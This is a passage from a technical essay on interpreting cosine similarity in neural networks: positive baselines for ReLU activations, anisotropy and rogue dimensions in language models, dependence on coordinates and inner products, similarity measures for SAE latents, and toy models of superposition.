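Suppose that 100 of 1,000 coordinates have a variance of 9 and the other 900 have a variance of 1. The variances add up to 1,800 and their squares to 9,000, so D is 1,800²/9,000, or 360. The cosines between independent draws from this distribution have a spread of about 1/√D, or 0.053. Comparing this with 1/√1,000, or 0.032, would wrongly suggest that the units overlap more than expected by chance. The approximation gets worse when one or two directions have most of the variance. It is also less reliable for nearest neighbours than for the spread,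 because the highest cosines depend on the tails of the distribution.

The previous section showed that the mean and spread of the units' cosines determine D. Calculating D from the same units and converting it back into an expected cosine therefore returns almost the same numbers, so the comparison would nearly always show agreement. A test of whether the spread is surprising needs a covariance from another source, such as the inputs to the layer.

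### Why activation profiles have a positive baseline

ReLU neurons never have negative activations, so the cosine of two activation profiles can't be negative. It is usually well above zero even for independent neurons. Over many inputs, the average product of two independent activations is the product of their averages. The cosine therefore equals the product of the two neurons' ratios of average activation to root mean square activation.

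If a ReLU neuron's total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and its average squared activation is 1/2. Two such neurons with independent inputs have a cosine of (1/(2π))/(1/2), which is 1/π, or about 0.32.

Suppose each unit fires on a fraction p of inputs, always with the same strength. If that strength is 1, the average activation and the average squared activation are both p, so two independent units have a cosine of p²/p = p. If they fire at different rates p and q, the cosine is √(pq). Variation in strength lowers this baseline. If the strength when active has mean m and mean square s, the baseline for two units of the same kind is pm²/s. The rectified normal neuron is active half the time and has m²/s = 2/π, so its baseline is again 1/π.

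The baseline therefore depends on how often units fire. If units are independent and fire on 30 per cent of inputs in one layer and 10 per cent in another, the layers' mean cosines are 0.3 and 0.1. Comparing these means would make the sparser layer look less redundant.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows the same effect with 500 synthetic vectors drawn from each of several distributions, in up to 10,000 dimensions. For distributions with no negative values, such as Poisson counts, the mean cosine settled at a clearly positive level as the dimension grew. The formula above predicts 0.75 for the Poisson counts, which had an average of 3. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the mean cosine close to zero for all the distributions in high dimensions. The spread shrank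 roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

We can use the baseline to convert a mean cosine into a correlation. Suppose all the units have the same baseline b and rescale their activations so that the average square is 1. The squared average is then b and the variance is 1 − b. If two units have a correlation ρ, their cosine is

b + (1 − b)ρ.

For a layer of rectified normal units with an observed mean cosine of 0.33, this gives 0.33 = 0.318 + 0.682ρ, so the average correlation is about 0.02. Almost all of the apparent similarity arises because activations are never negative. In a sparse layer whose units fire at constant strength on 2 per cent of inputs, a mean cosine of 0.12 gives an average correlation of (0.12 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.10. The sparse layer's units are about six times as correlated, even though their mean cosine is much lower.

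In a real layer the units have different baselines, so it is simpler to compute Pearson correlations directly than to correct the mean afterwards.

### Shared offsets in word vectors

Vectors with both positive and negative coordinates can also share an offset. The best-known example is contextual word vectors, the activations a language model computes for a word in a particular sentence. These vectors represent inputs rather than units, but a shared offset affects their cosine similarity in the same way.

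Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the mean cosine between randomly chosen words in three language models. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last, where the vectors of two random words pointed in nearly the same direction. This preference for some directions is usually called anisotropy.

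This result changes how to interpret other cosines. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model barely adjusts the word to its context. But if they average 0.99, the same word in two contexts is less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore calculated a random-word baseline for every layer and subtracted it. After this correction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more similar than random words.

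A large average vector is enough to produce such values. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies vectors averaged over all occurrences of a word or word fragment. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, these vectors were typically about 0.8 times as far from their common centre as that centre was from the origin. In the last layer, the ratio was 0.3. If the deviations from the centre are orthogonal to it and to one another, a ratio r gives a cosine of 1/(1 + r²). That is 0.61 for a ratio of 0.8 and 0.92 for a ratio of 0.3, close to what Ethayarajh found for individual words. The model can produce these cosines by adding much the same vector to every word, even if it doesn't otherwise represent different words in similar ways.

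Sometimes the offset is concentrated in very few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into contributions from each of the 768 coordinates and averaged each one over 500,000 pairs of words. In XLNet's eleventh layer, the mean cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent of it. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates contributed 97 per cent of a mean of 0.89. They called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". In XLNet's final layer, one rogue dimension had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate stayed at 180, two vectors with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.99.

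These coordinates had much less influence on the models' predictions than on the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted words hardly changed. The high mean cosine therefore revealed little about the information those models used.

A dominant coordinate can affect the mean and the spread separately. It raises the mean if it is large and constant, because it adds about the same amount to every cosine. If it averages zero but varies widely, it does not change the mean but makes some pairs look very similar and others opposite. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second effect by removing the coordinate that contributed most to the mean. In BERT's eleventh layer, the cosines calculated without it explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones, and most of the pairs that had ranked as most similar no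 longer did.

More recent work finds similar offsets in other models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state. That is an angle of 0.8 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for a cosine of 0.99. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports anisotropy ranging from 0.491 to 0.997 across twelve models. With baselines this far apart, a raw cosine of 0.9 could be high for one model and low for another.

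Weight vectors can have an offset too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examines a language model's unembedding vectors, the weights that convert its final activations into a score for each possible next word. Their average cosine with their mean vector was 0.518. The average cosine between pairs must therefore be at least about 0.518², or 0.27, by the identity for the signed mean.

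Researchers disagree about how to remove an offset. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising every coordinate, which improved agreement with human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. Subtracting only the mean (centring) also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates still varied too much. Brzozowski and Chung argue that centring is sufficient and that dividing by standard deviations gives unwarranted importance to an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They measured near-zero mean cosines after centring, but this doesn't show that centring is sufficient, because centring alone tends to produce such values.

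### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline keeps some properties of the data and randomises the rest, so each one tests a different claim.

| Baseline | What stays the same | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The number of units and of dimensions | Do the cosines differ from those of vectors with no preferred direction? |
| Random signs | Every cosine apart from its sign | Do the vectors point the same way along the axes they share? |
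| Shuffled inputs | Each unit's own activation values | Do units respond to the same inputs more than their activity levels imply? |
| Covariance-matched samples | The average vector and the variance in every direction | Are there clusters or duplicates beyond the overall shape of the cloud? |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the data and the way of choosing initial weights | Did training change how similar the units are? |

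The random-direction baseline is the easiest to calculate and the easiest to exceed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares three copies of a language model trained on different kinds of bad advice, and measures whether training shifted their activations in the same direction. On its index of sharing, random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions give about 0.014. But the analysis first removed a component common to all three copies, and that step alone leaves some correlation. When Nadaf applied the same steps to random changes of matching size, the index was 0.11. A result of 0.10 would therefore not have shown any sharing, even though it is seven times the random-direction figure. The actual result was 0.90, far above both baselines.

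Huang and colleagues likewise treated random directions as an idealised reference, because their vectors could be anisotropic. As a check, they reversed the signs of vectors at random and recalculated their averages. This is a good baseline for the signed mean because each vector stays on the same axis. It can't test the mean absolute cosine or the effective dimension, because reversing a vector changes neither.

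For activation profiles, shuffling is usually more informative. We randomly reassign each unit's activations to inputs, using a different order for each unit. This preserves how often and how strongly each unit fires but breaks any connection between units. On average, the shuffled cosines equal the product of ratios given earlier, so the shuffle includes the positive baseline for ReLU neurons. It also gives the spread and nearest-neighbour cosine expected by chance, which the formula does not.

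Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed this approach for comparing whole networks. They compute a similarity score, then shuffle the matching between the two networks' inputs and recompute the score, typically 200 times. From the shuffled scores, they find a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. They rescale the observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.25.

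The correction changed a conclusion of earlier research, that vision models and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of these models on 1,024 images with matching texts. For linear CKA, a widely used score, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A score based on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models kept a correlation of about 0.85.

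They also found that the baseline must use the same final statistic as the result. The highest value among many comparisons increases as more comparisons are searched. They proved that this inflation grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the same form as in the nearest-neighbour formula. Correcting each comparison separately and then taking the highest still left some inflation in their simulations. The baseline for the nearest-neighbour cosine should therefore be computed by finding every unit's nearest neighbour afresh in each shuffle, rather than by comparing the original nearest-neighbour pairs with typical shuffled pairs.

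A stricter test uses covariance-matched samples, which are artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. By the argument about effective dimension, these vectors will have nearly the same mean squared cosine as the originals, so a match is uninformative. The distribution of similarity can still differ, for instance in whether a few pairs are almost identical.

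Abrahao shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. The study clustered the average activations for different words and compared the variance within clusters with that in random groupings. Over the full vocabulary, the clusters were tighter by factors of 703 to 865. Artificial clouds with the same covariance but no linguistic content gave factors of 458 to 769, because clustering works well on any elongated cloud. A large factor alone is therefore not evidence of learned categories. Across all the comparisons, the factor for real activations was only 1.1 to 1.75 times that for the artificial clouds. Abrahao regards this as a lower estimate of the learned structure, because real categories also affect the covariance, which the artificial clouds share.

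Untrained versions of the models, by contrast, had about a tenth as much category structure as the trained ones. The two results are compatible because training produced most of the structure, but much of that structure is a cloud stretched along certain directions rather than separate clusters.

An untrained network is the natural baseline for claims about what training does. Its weight vectors usually resemble random directions, since most networks start with random weights, but its activation profiles may not, because they also depend on the data. If all inputs share a large offset, many untrained ReLU neurons are active on either nearly every input or almost none. Two neurons that are always active at nearly constant strength have activation profiles with a cosine close to 1, even before training.

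### Pairs are not independent observations

A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, which makes the mean cosine look extremely precise. If the pairs were independent, its standard error would be the spread divided by √499,500, or 0.00014 for a spread of 0.1.

But all these pairs come from only 1,000 vectors, and their cosines constrain one another. If a unit has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. More importantly, a unit close to a shared direction has a higher cosine with most of the other 999 units, and replacing it would change all 999 of its cosines together.

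When units are drawn independently from a population, we can better estimate the standard error of the overall mean from each unit's average cosine with all the others. If s is the standard deviation of these averages across n units, the standard error is about 2s/√n. With s = 0.05 and n = 1,000, it is 0.0032, more than 20 times the naive figure. A difference of 0.001 between two layers would then be well within the noise, even though it would appear highly significant if we treated pairs as independent.

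The units of one trained network aren't independent draws, because training adjusts them together. Supporting a claim about a training method therefore requires several separately trained networks, with one mean cosine from each. Kong and colleagues calculate their standard errors this way, over repeated trials.

Activation profiles raise a similar problem with inputs. Neighbouring words in a text tend to produce related activations, so 10,000 words from ten documents contain less information than 10,000 words from separate documents. For this reason, Nadaf counts each prompt as one observation, rather than each of the model's answers to it. Gröger and colleagues warn that ordinary shuffling assumes interchangeable inputs. If the inputs come in groups, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping. Otherwise the baseline will vary too little, and chance similarities will look significant.

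### Duplicates that look like chance

A mean and a spread close to their chance values don't rule out redundancy. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, including 100 pairs of exact duplicates, and every other pair is orthogonal. Of the 499,500 cosines, 100 are 1 and the rest are 0. The signed mean is 100/499,500, or about 0.0002, and the spread is about 0.014.

The cosine similarities in the first layer have a spread of 0.014, the same as for random vectors in about 5,000 dimensions, since 1/√5,000 is 0.014. Both layers also have an effective dimension of about 833. But a tenth of the units in the first layer are redundant, while no unit in the random layer has a close match.

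| Statistic | 100 duplicate pairs, otherwise orthogonal | 1,000 random vectors in 5,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Spread | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| Effective dimension | 833 | 833 |
| Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Highest cosine | 1 | 0.07 |

The signed mean of 0.0002 is distinguishable from zero, since its standard error would be only 0.00002 for ideal random vectors. But a shared offset of length 0.014 would also produce this mean, so it doesn't show that the layer contains duplicates. The mean absolute cosine is misleading because it makes the layer with duplicates look less redundant than chance.

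Of the usual summary statistics, only the nearest-neighbour cosine reveals the problem. It is 1 for 200 units and 0 for the other 800, so its mean is 0.20. A layer in which every unit has a nearest neighbour at cosine 0.20 would have the same mean, so it is worth also reporting how many units have a nearest neighbour above a high threshold such as 0.9.

Duplicates are just as hard to detect from the spread against a more realistic background. If the 900 distinct directions are random in 1,000 dimensions, duplicating 100 of them raises the spread from about 0.032 to 0.035, and a slight preference for some directions would raise it as much. But the duplicates also raise the average nearest-neighbour cosine from about 0.10 to 0.28.

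## How the result depends on the choice of vectors and coordinates

Even with a suitable baseline, a cosine depends on the coordinates we use for the vectors. Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still have very different cosines between their weight vectors.

Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, and two neurons in the next layer compute the totals a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. The next layer's incoming weight vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we divide the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation becomes a₁/10. If we also multiply the next layer's weights on that neuron by 10, the totals stay the same, but the next layer's incoming weight vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98.

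The same change has the opposite effect on directions that describe the layer's activations, such as an SAE's decoder directions. Two such directions that were (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.98.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes the general case. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible linear transformation, and the layer still computes Wh. The title takes the word "gauge" from physics, where it means a choice of description that has no observable consequences.

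Cain inserted such transformations into two small trained image classifiers. Both still made the same prediction for every test image, but the cosines between the activation vectors of different images changed by an average of 0.13 in the handwritten-digit classifier and 0.05 in the photograph classifier. With a stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37 per cent of the photographs had a different nearest neighbour. These cosines compare inputs rather than units, but feature directions in the same layer change in the same way.

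If one vector is a multiple of another, it remains the same multiple after any invertible linear transformation, so cosines of 1 and −1 never change. These transformations also preserve linear dependence. Other cosines can change. For example, if 768 weight vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly independent, some choices of coordinates make them all orthogonal and others give every pair a cosine of 0.99. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which transformations preserve which common measures. Any invertible linear transformation preserves rank, but generally only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines and the participation ratio.

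### What architecture and training fix

Most networks don't have this much freedom. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a transformation that mixes neurons needs an extra step after it, which Cain added. Without that step, we can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. These changes don't affect the cosines between the neurons' activation profiles, but they can affect the weight vectors of neighbouring layers, as in the example.

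In language models, normalisation usually limits the choice of coordinates further. The layers read from and add to a shared vector, the residual stream, and normalise it before reading. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Rotating the vector doesn't change the root mean square, but stretching it unevenly does. If we multiply the gains into the weights that follow, the only coordinate changes still allowed are rotations and reflections, combined with one overall scale, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). These changes preserve cosines.

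*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that when the gains are kept separate, the only rotations generally permitted are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Random changes of this kind altered the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses a different normalisation method that doesn't permit this, altered its outputs by more than 100.

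Two ambiguities remain. First, we can divide a gain by 10 and multiply all the weights that read that coordinate by 10, which reproduces the example above inside a language model. We therefore need to multiply the gains into the incoming weight vectors before comparing them. The second ambiguity arises with LayerNorm, the normalization method in GPT-2, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Adding the same number to every coordinate of an outgoing weight vector changes its cosines but has no effect on any layer that reads through LayerNorm. Subtracting each outgoing vector's average before computing cosines removes this ambiguity.

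Cosines are much more arbitrary inside an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between words. The dot product of a query vector and a key vector determines how much one word draws on another. Any invertible transformation of the queries preserves these dot products if we transform the keys to compensate, but this can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to other keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore lead KeyDiff to discard the keys of different words. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they propose a measure that avoids this ambiguity. It is the average squared change in the dot products with actual queries when one key replaces another.

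Training can also determine the coordinates. Steck and colleagues, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), studied recommendation models that predict ratings from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. One training objective allowed any rescaling of the individual coordinates, so the cosines were arbitrary. Another penalised the size of the two sets of vectors separately, much as weight decay penalises large weights, and allowed only rotations, which leave cosines unchanged. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) concludes that the problem comes from the training objective rather than the cosine, and proves that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because computing the cosine already includes that step.

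One could also reply that training produces one particular set of weights, whose cosines are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that the cosines describe the weights and the training procedure, not the function the network computes. To generalise from the cosines, researchers need to show that they recur across training runs.

### Choosing a different inner product

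Changing coordinates has the same effect on cosines as keeping the original vectors and changing the inner product, which is the rule for taking dot products. Some researchers have therefore looked for an inner product that suits the model better than the ordinary one.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the usual training objective doesn't favour any particular inner product. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final activations and that word's unembedding vector. Any invertible transformation of the unembedding vectors leaves the scores unchanged if the activations change to compensate. The objective depends only on the probabilities computed from these scores, so it is unchanged too.

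"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes that concepts which can vary independently should be orthogonal. For example, a word's language and its gender can vary independently, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The paper calls an inner product with this property causal. With some further assumptions, it derives a family of candidates with one free number per dimension. It gives no principle for choosing among them and uses the simplest, which divides out the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary.

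The choice of inner product affected which concepts looked similar. In LLaMA-2, the direction from English to French had a low ordinary cosine with the directions from French to German and French to Spanish, but a high similarity under the causal inner product. The direction from common to rare words had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts, but much lower causal ones. For most pairs of independent concepts, both inner products gave values near zero in LLaMA-2, but only the causal one did in Gemma-2B.

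Near-zero cosines are weak evidence that the inner product is right. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues found the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. Whitening, which divides out the covariance, gives the vectors equal variance in every direction, and most pairs of vectors spread this way in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

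Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, apply a similar correction to the activations of every layer. In all the model families they tested, the angles between activation vectors centred on 90 degrees only after the correction. They conclude that the correction captures the underlying geometry, but it would produce angles near 90 degrees whether or not it did. After the correction, the squared length of the average vector can't exceed 1, while the vectors' squared lengths average d, the number of dimensions. The mean cosine is therefore at most about 1/d if the vectors have similar lengths and come from the same distribution as the sample used for the correction.

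Hu and colleagues justify the correction by extending Park and colleagues' argument from the last layer to all the others. This extension is doubtful for models with normalisation, because the intermediate layers allow rotations but not uneven stretching.

Whitened cosines stay the same after a change of coordinates if we recompute the covariance, which is why Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice. But whitening also magnifies directions that hardly vary. In Cain's digit network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest. If the narrowest directions are mostly noise, the whitened cosines will be mostly noise too.

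### Direction, firing and effect

For SAE latents, the choice of vector matters at least as much as the choice of coordinates. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova and colleagues compare three similarities between latents:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder directions.
- Activation similarity is the cosine between the two activation profiles, without subtracting their averages.
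- Causal similarity compares effects. For each latent, we remove its contribution on every input, record how the model's outputs change, and join the changes into one long vector. The similarity is the cosine between two such vectors.

All three are ordinary cosines, but the vectors are in different spaces. A decoder direction has one coordinate per dimension of the layer, an activation profile has one per input, and a vector of effects has one coordinate for each combination of input and output.

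Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two constructions that latents' decoder directions can be completely independent of how the latents fire. In the first, the layer's activations always lie along a single direction g, with a strength z that varies between inputs. One latent fires with strength z when z is at most 2, and another fires with strength z when z is greater than 2. Both have decoder direction g, so their contributions always sum to zg and the reconstruction is exact. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their activation cosine is 0 because they never fire together.

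In the second construction, the activations are z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal. Two latents always fire with strength z, and one writes g₁ while the other writes g₂. The reconstruction is again exact, but the values are reversed, with an activation cosine of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0.

In both constructions, a single latent that fires with strength z could replace the two, writing g in the first case and g₁ + g₂ in the second. A test using only decoder cosines would miss the second redundancy, and a test using only activation cosines would miss the first. Deleting either latent without adjusting the other would still damage the reconstruction.

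The proof shows that such decompositions exist, but not that training finds them. An ordinary ReLU encoder couldn't produce the first latent in the first construction from z alone, because its activation would have to rise with z and then drop to zero. But trained SAEs do contain latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. The second construction is less likely to survive training, for the reason Zhang and Wang gave about latents with the same encoder direction.

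### How effects combine direction and firing

Causal similarity depends on both the latents' directions and their firing, and under a strong simplification it is the product of two cosines. A small change in a layer's activations changes the model's outputs approximately linearly. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each activation coordinate. If a latent fires with strength h and has decoder direction d, removing it changes the outputs by about −hJd.

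If J is the same for every input, the strengths and directions separate, and the linearised causal similarity of latents j and k is

(activation cosine of j and k) × (cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ).

The second factor is the cosine between two decoder directions after J has transformed each into a change in the outputs. This is equivalent to using a different inner product on the original directions, which weights each direction by its effect on the outputs.

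The transformation can change a decoder cosine from nearly 1 to −1. Suppose two latents have decoder directions proportional to (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98, and the first coordinate has no effect on the outputs. One latent then raises exactly the outputs that the other lowers, so the transformed cosine is −1. Orthogonal decoder directions can also have identical effects on the outputs.

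The formula also implies that causal similarity can't exceed the activation cosine. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives rarely fired together. If every firing had the same strength, their activation cosine would be 7/√(316 × 57), or about 0.05. With a constant Jacobian, their causal similarity would be no higher, even though both decoder directions promote the same next word. Two latents can therefore have low causal similarity because they fire on different inputs, even if they have similar effects when active.

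The product is exact only if the outputs are a linear function of the activations plus a constant. In a real network, the Jacobian varies between inputs, partly because of normalisation. For this case, Suvorikova and colleagues prove a weaker limit, in which the activation cosine gives more weight to inputs where the latents have large effects.

The linear approximation can also fail when a latent's contribution is large. One of their examples is an output equal to z + Kz³, where K is a constant. At z = 0 the slope is 1 and the curvature is zero, so the linear estimate for removing a contribution of 1 is a change of −1. Removing it moves z from 0 to −1, which actually changes the output by −1 − K, or −10 if K is 9. Removing each latent and measuring the effect avoids this error but requires running the model again each time.

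### What a claim of redundancy has to specify

Yao and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are comparing, where in the network they measured it, how they obtained it and what they conclude. For redundancy, this means naming the vectors, the coordinates and the sense of "redundant", all of which differ among the three similarities between latents.

| Vectors compared | Effect of an invertible change of coordinates | What a cosine of 1 establishes |
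|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | Can change any cosine except 1 and −1 | The latents write the same direction, perhaps on different inputs |
| Activation profiles | None, if the encoder changes to compensate | The latents fire in fixed proportion on the inputs tested, so one latent could replace both |
| Effects on outputs | None, if the later layers change to compensate | Removing either latent changes the outputs in the same pattern |

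The last two rows apply to an existing SAE whose weights we adjust along with the coordinates. Training a new SAE in stretched coordinates could produce different latents, because its reconstruction error would give more weight to the stretched directions. Effects also depend on which outputs we record. For example, adding the same number to every word's score doesn't affect the probabilities but can change the cosine between two vectors of score changes.

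The claim "The neurons in this layer have a low mean cosine, so they are not redundant" leaves all three points open. A more precise claim would be that few pairs of incoming weight vectors have a cosine above 0.9 after the normalisation gains are multiplied into the weights. That would be evidence against near-duplicate incoming weight vectors, but it wouldn't rule out neurons that fire together on real inputs or that the network could do without.

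## Experiments in which the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have little to check a cosine against. They therefore generate artificial data from a chosen set of features, train a small network on it, and compare the directions the network learns with the chosen features.

### The toy model of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design that most later work follows. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a table of weights to compress it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and uses the same weights to expand it back to n. It then adds a bias to each output and applies the ReLU. Training makes the outputs match the inputs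 as closely as possible.

Each feature i has a vector of m weights, Wᵢ, which is its direction in the compressed space. If only feature j is active, with strength 1, output i is the ReLU of Wᵢ·Wⱼ plus a bias. The dot product of two features' vectors therefore measures how much one feature disturbs the other's output.

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features. With the ReLU, it does the same if features are active most of the time, but it represents more features as they become rarer. The ReLU makes this possible because it removes negative errors. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, the other's output is negative before the ReLU and zero after it, which is correct. The outputs are wrong only when both are active, which hardly ever happens if the features are rare. A positive dot product causes an error whenever either feature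 is active, although a slightly negative bias can cancel a small error.

To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. This is the same quantity as the feature capacity described earlier. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. The dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular arrangement.

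| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Cosines within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 | 3/8 | Several values |

The network places many such groups in orthogonal subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere with one another.

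Opposite pairs are stable over a wide range of sparsity, and they make measures of redundancy disagree. If 60 independent features fill 30 dimensions in opposite pairs, 30 of the 1,770 cosines are −1 and the rest are 0. The signed mean is −0.017 and the spread is 0.13, compared with 0.18 for random directions. The mean absolute cosine is 0.017, about a ninth of its chance value. These values make the features look unusually distinct, but each feature's largest cosine in magnitude is 1, so a nearest-neighbour measure that ignores sign would wrongly class all 60 as duplicates.

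The regular shapes depend on the features being equally common. With five features in two dimensions, making one of them more frequent pushed the other four away from it and stretched the pentagon. When that feature became rare enough, the other four suddenly formed two opposite pairs and its vector shrank to zero. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

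### Packing thousands of features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* used nearly the same design to study why wider networks make smaller errors. Most of its networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, with one feature active per input on average. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so α = 0 makes all features equally common and a larger α makes them less equal. A modified training rule pushed every vector's length towards 1, which forced the network to represent all the features.

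The lengths then fell into two groups. The more frequent features, which the paper calls strongly represented, had vectors slightly longer than 1. They numbered about m²/2, up to the full 1,000, and their mean squared cosine was close to the minimum set by the Welch bound.

This match alone is weak evidence of careful packing, because with so many vectors the bound is close to the value for random directions. For 800 vectors in 40 dimensions, the bound is 0.0238 and the random value is 0.0250. The variance of the absolute cosines is better evidence. In an ideal arrangement they would all be equal. For random directions in 40 dimensions, the absolute cosines average 0.126, with a standard deviation of 0.095. In most of the trained networks, the variance among strongly represented features was much smaller than among random vectors.

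A spread below chance is therefore a sign of ordered packing, but in a large set of units this order is easier to detect from the absolute values of the cosines than from the signed values. For 800 vectors in 40 dimensions with a mean cosine near zero, the standard deviation of the signed cosines can fall only from 0.158 to 0.154, while that of the absolute cosines can fall from 0.095 to zero.

The exceptions were networks with very unequal feature frequencies, where the variance was sometimes higher than for random vectors. The paper attributes this to the network giving frequent features more room, so that they overlap less than rarer ones. If this is right, the features are still arranged systematically, and a variance above the random level doesn't mean the directions are random.

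The remaining, weakly represented features overlapped more. Their mean squared cosine was always above 1/m. In some networks it was close to 1, which means many rare features lay along almost the same line. These features are distinct by construction, but the network can barely distinguish them. In a trained network whose true features are unknown, one might mistake such vectors for duplicates.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, dropped the rule that kept vectors near length 1. With 10,000 equally common features, narrow networks left some out, and the vectors for those features shrank almost to zero. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. This critical width grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number of active features. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the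 expression is about 265, but the actual critical width also depends on a constant factor.

A feature whose vector has shrunk to nearly zero length counts as much in the mean cosine as one the network represents fully, so it is worth checking the lengths before averaging. Guo and colleagues also derived that, in a large network, a represented feature's squared cosines with the other features sum to approximately 1/h, where h is the number of dimensions the feature effectively occupies. More frequent features had a larger h, which is consistent with the explanation for the high variances.

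### The output layers of language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* also measured cosines in four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The largest model had about 70 billion weights. The paper treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature and used its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The mean squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The paper described the data as quite noisy and didn't fit a line to them.

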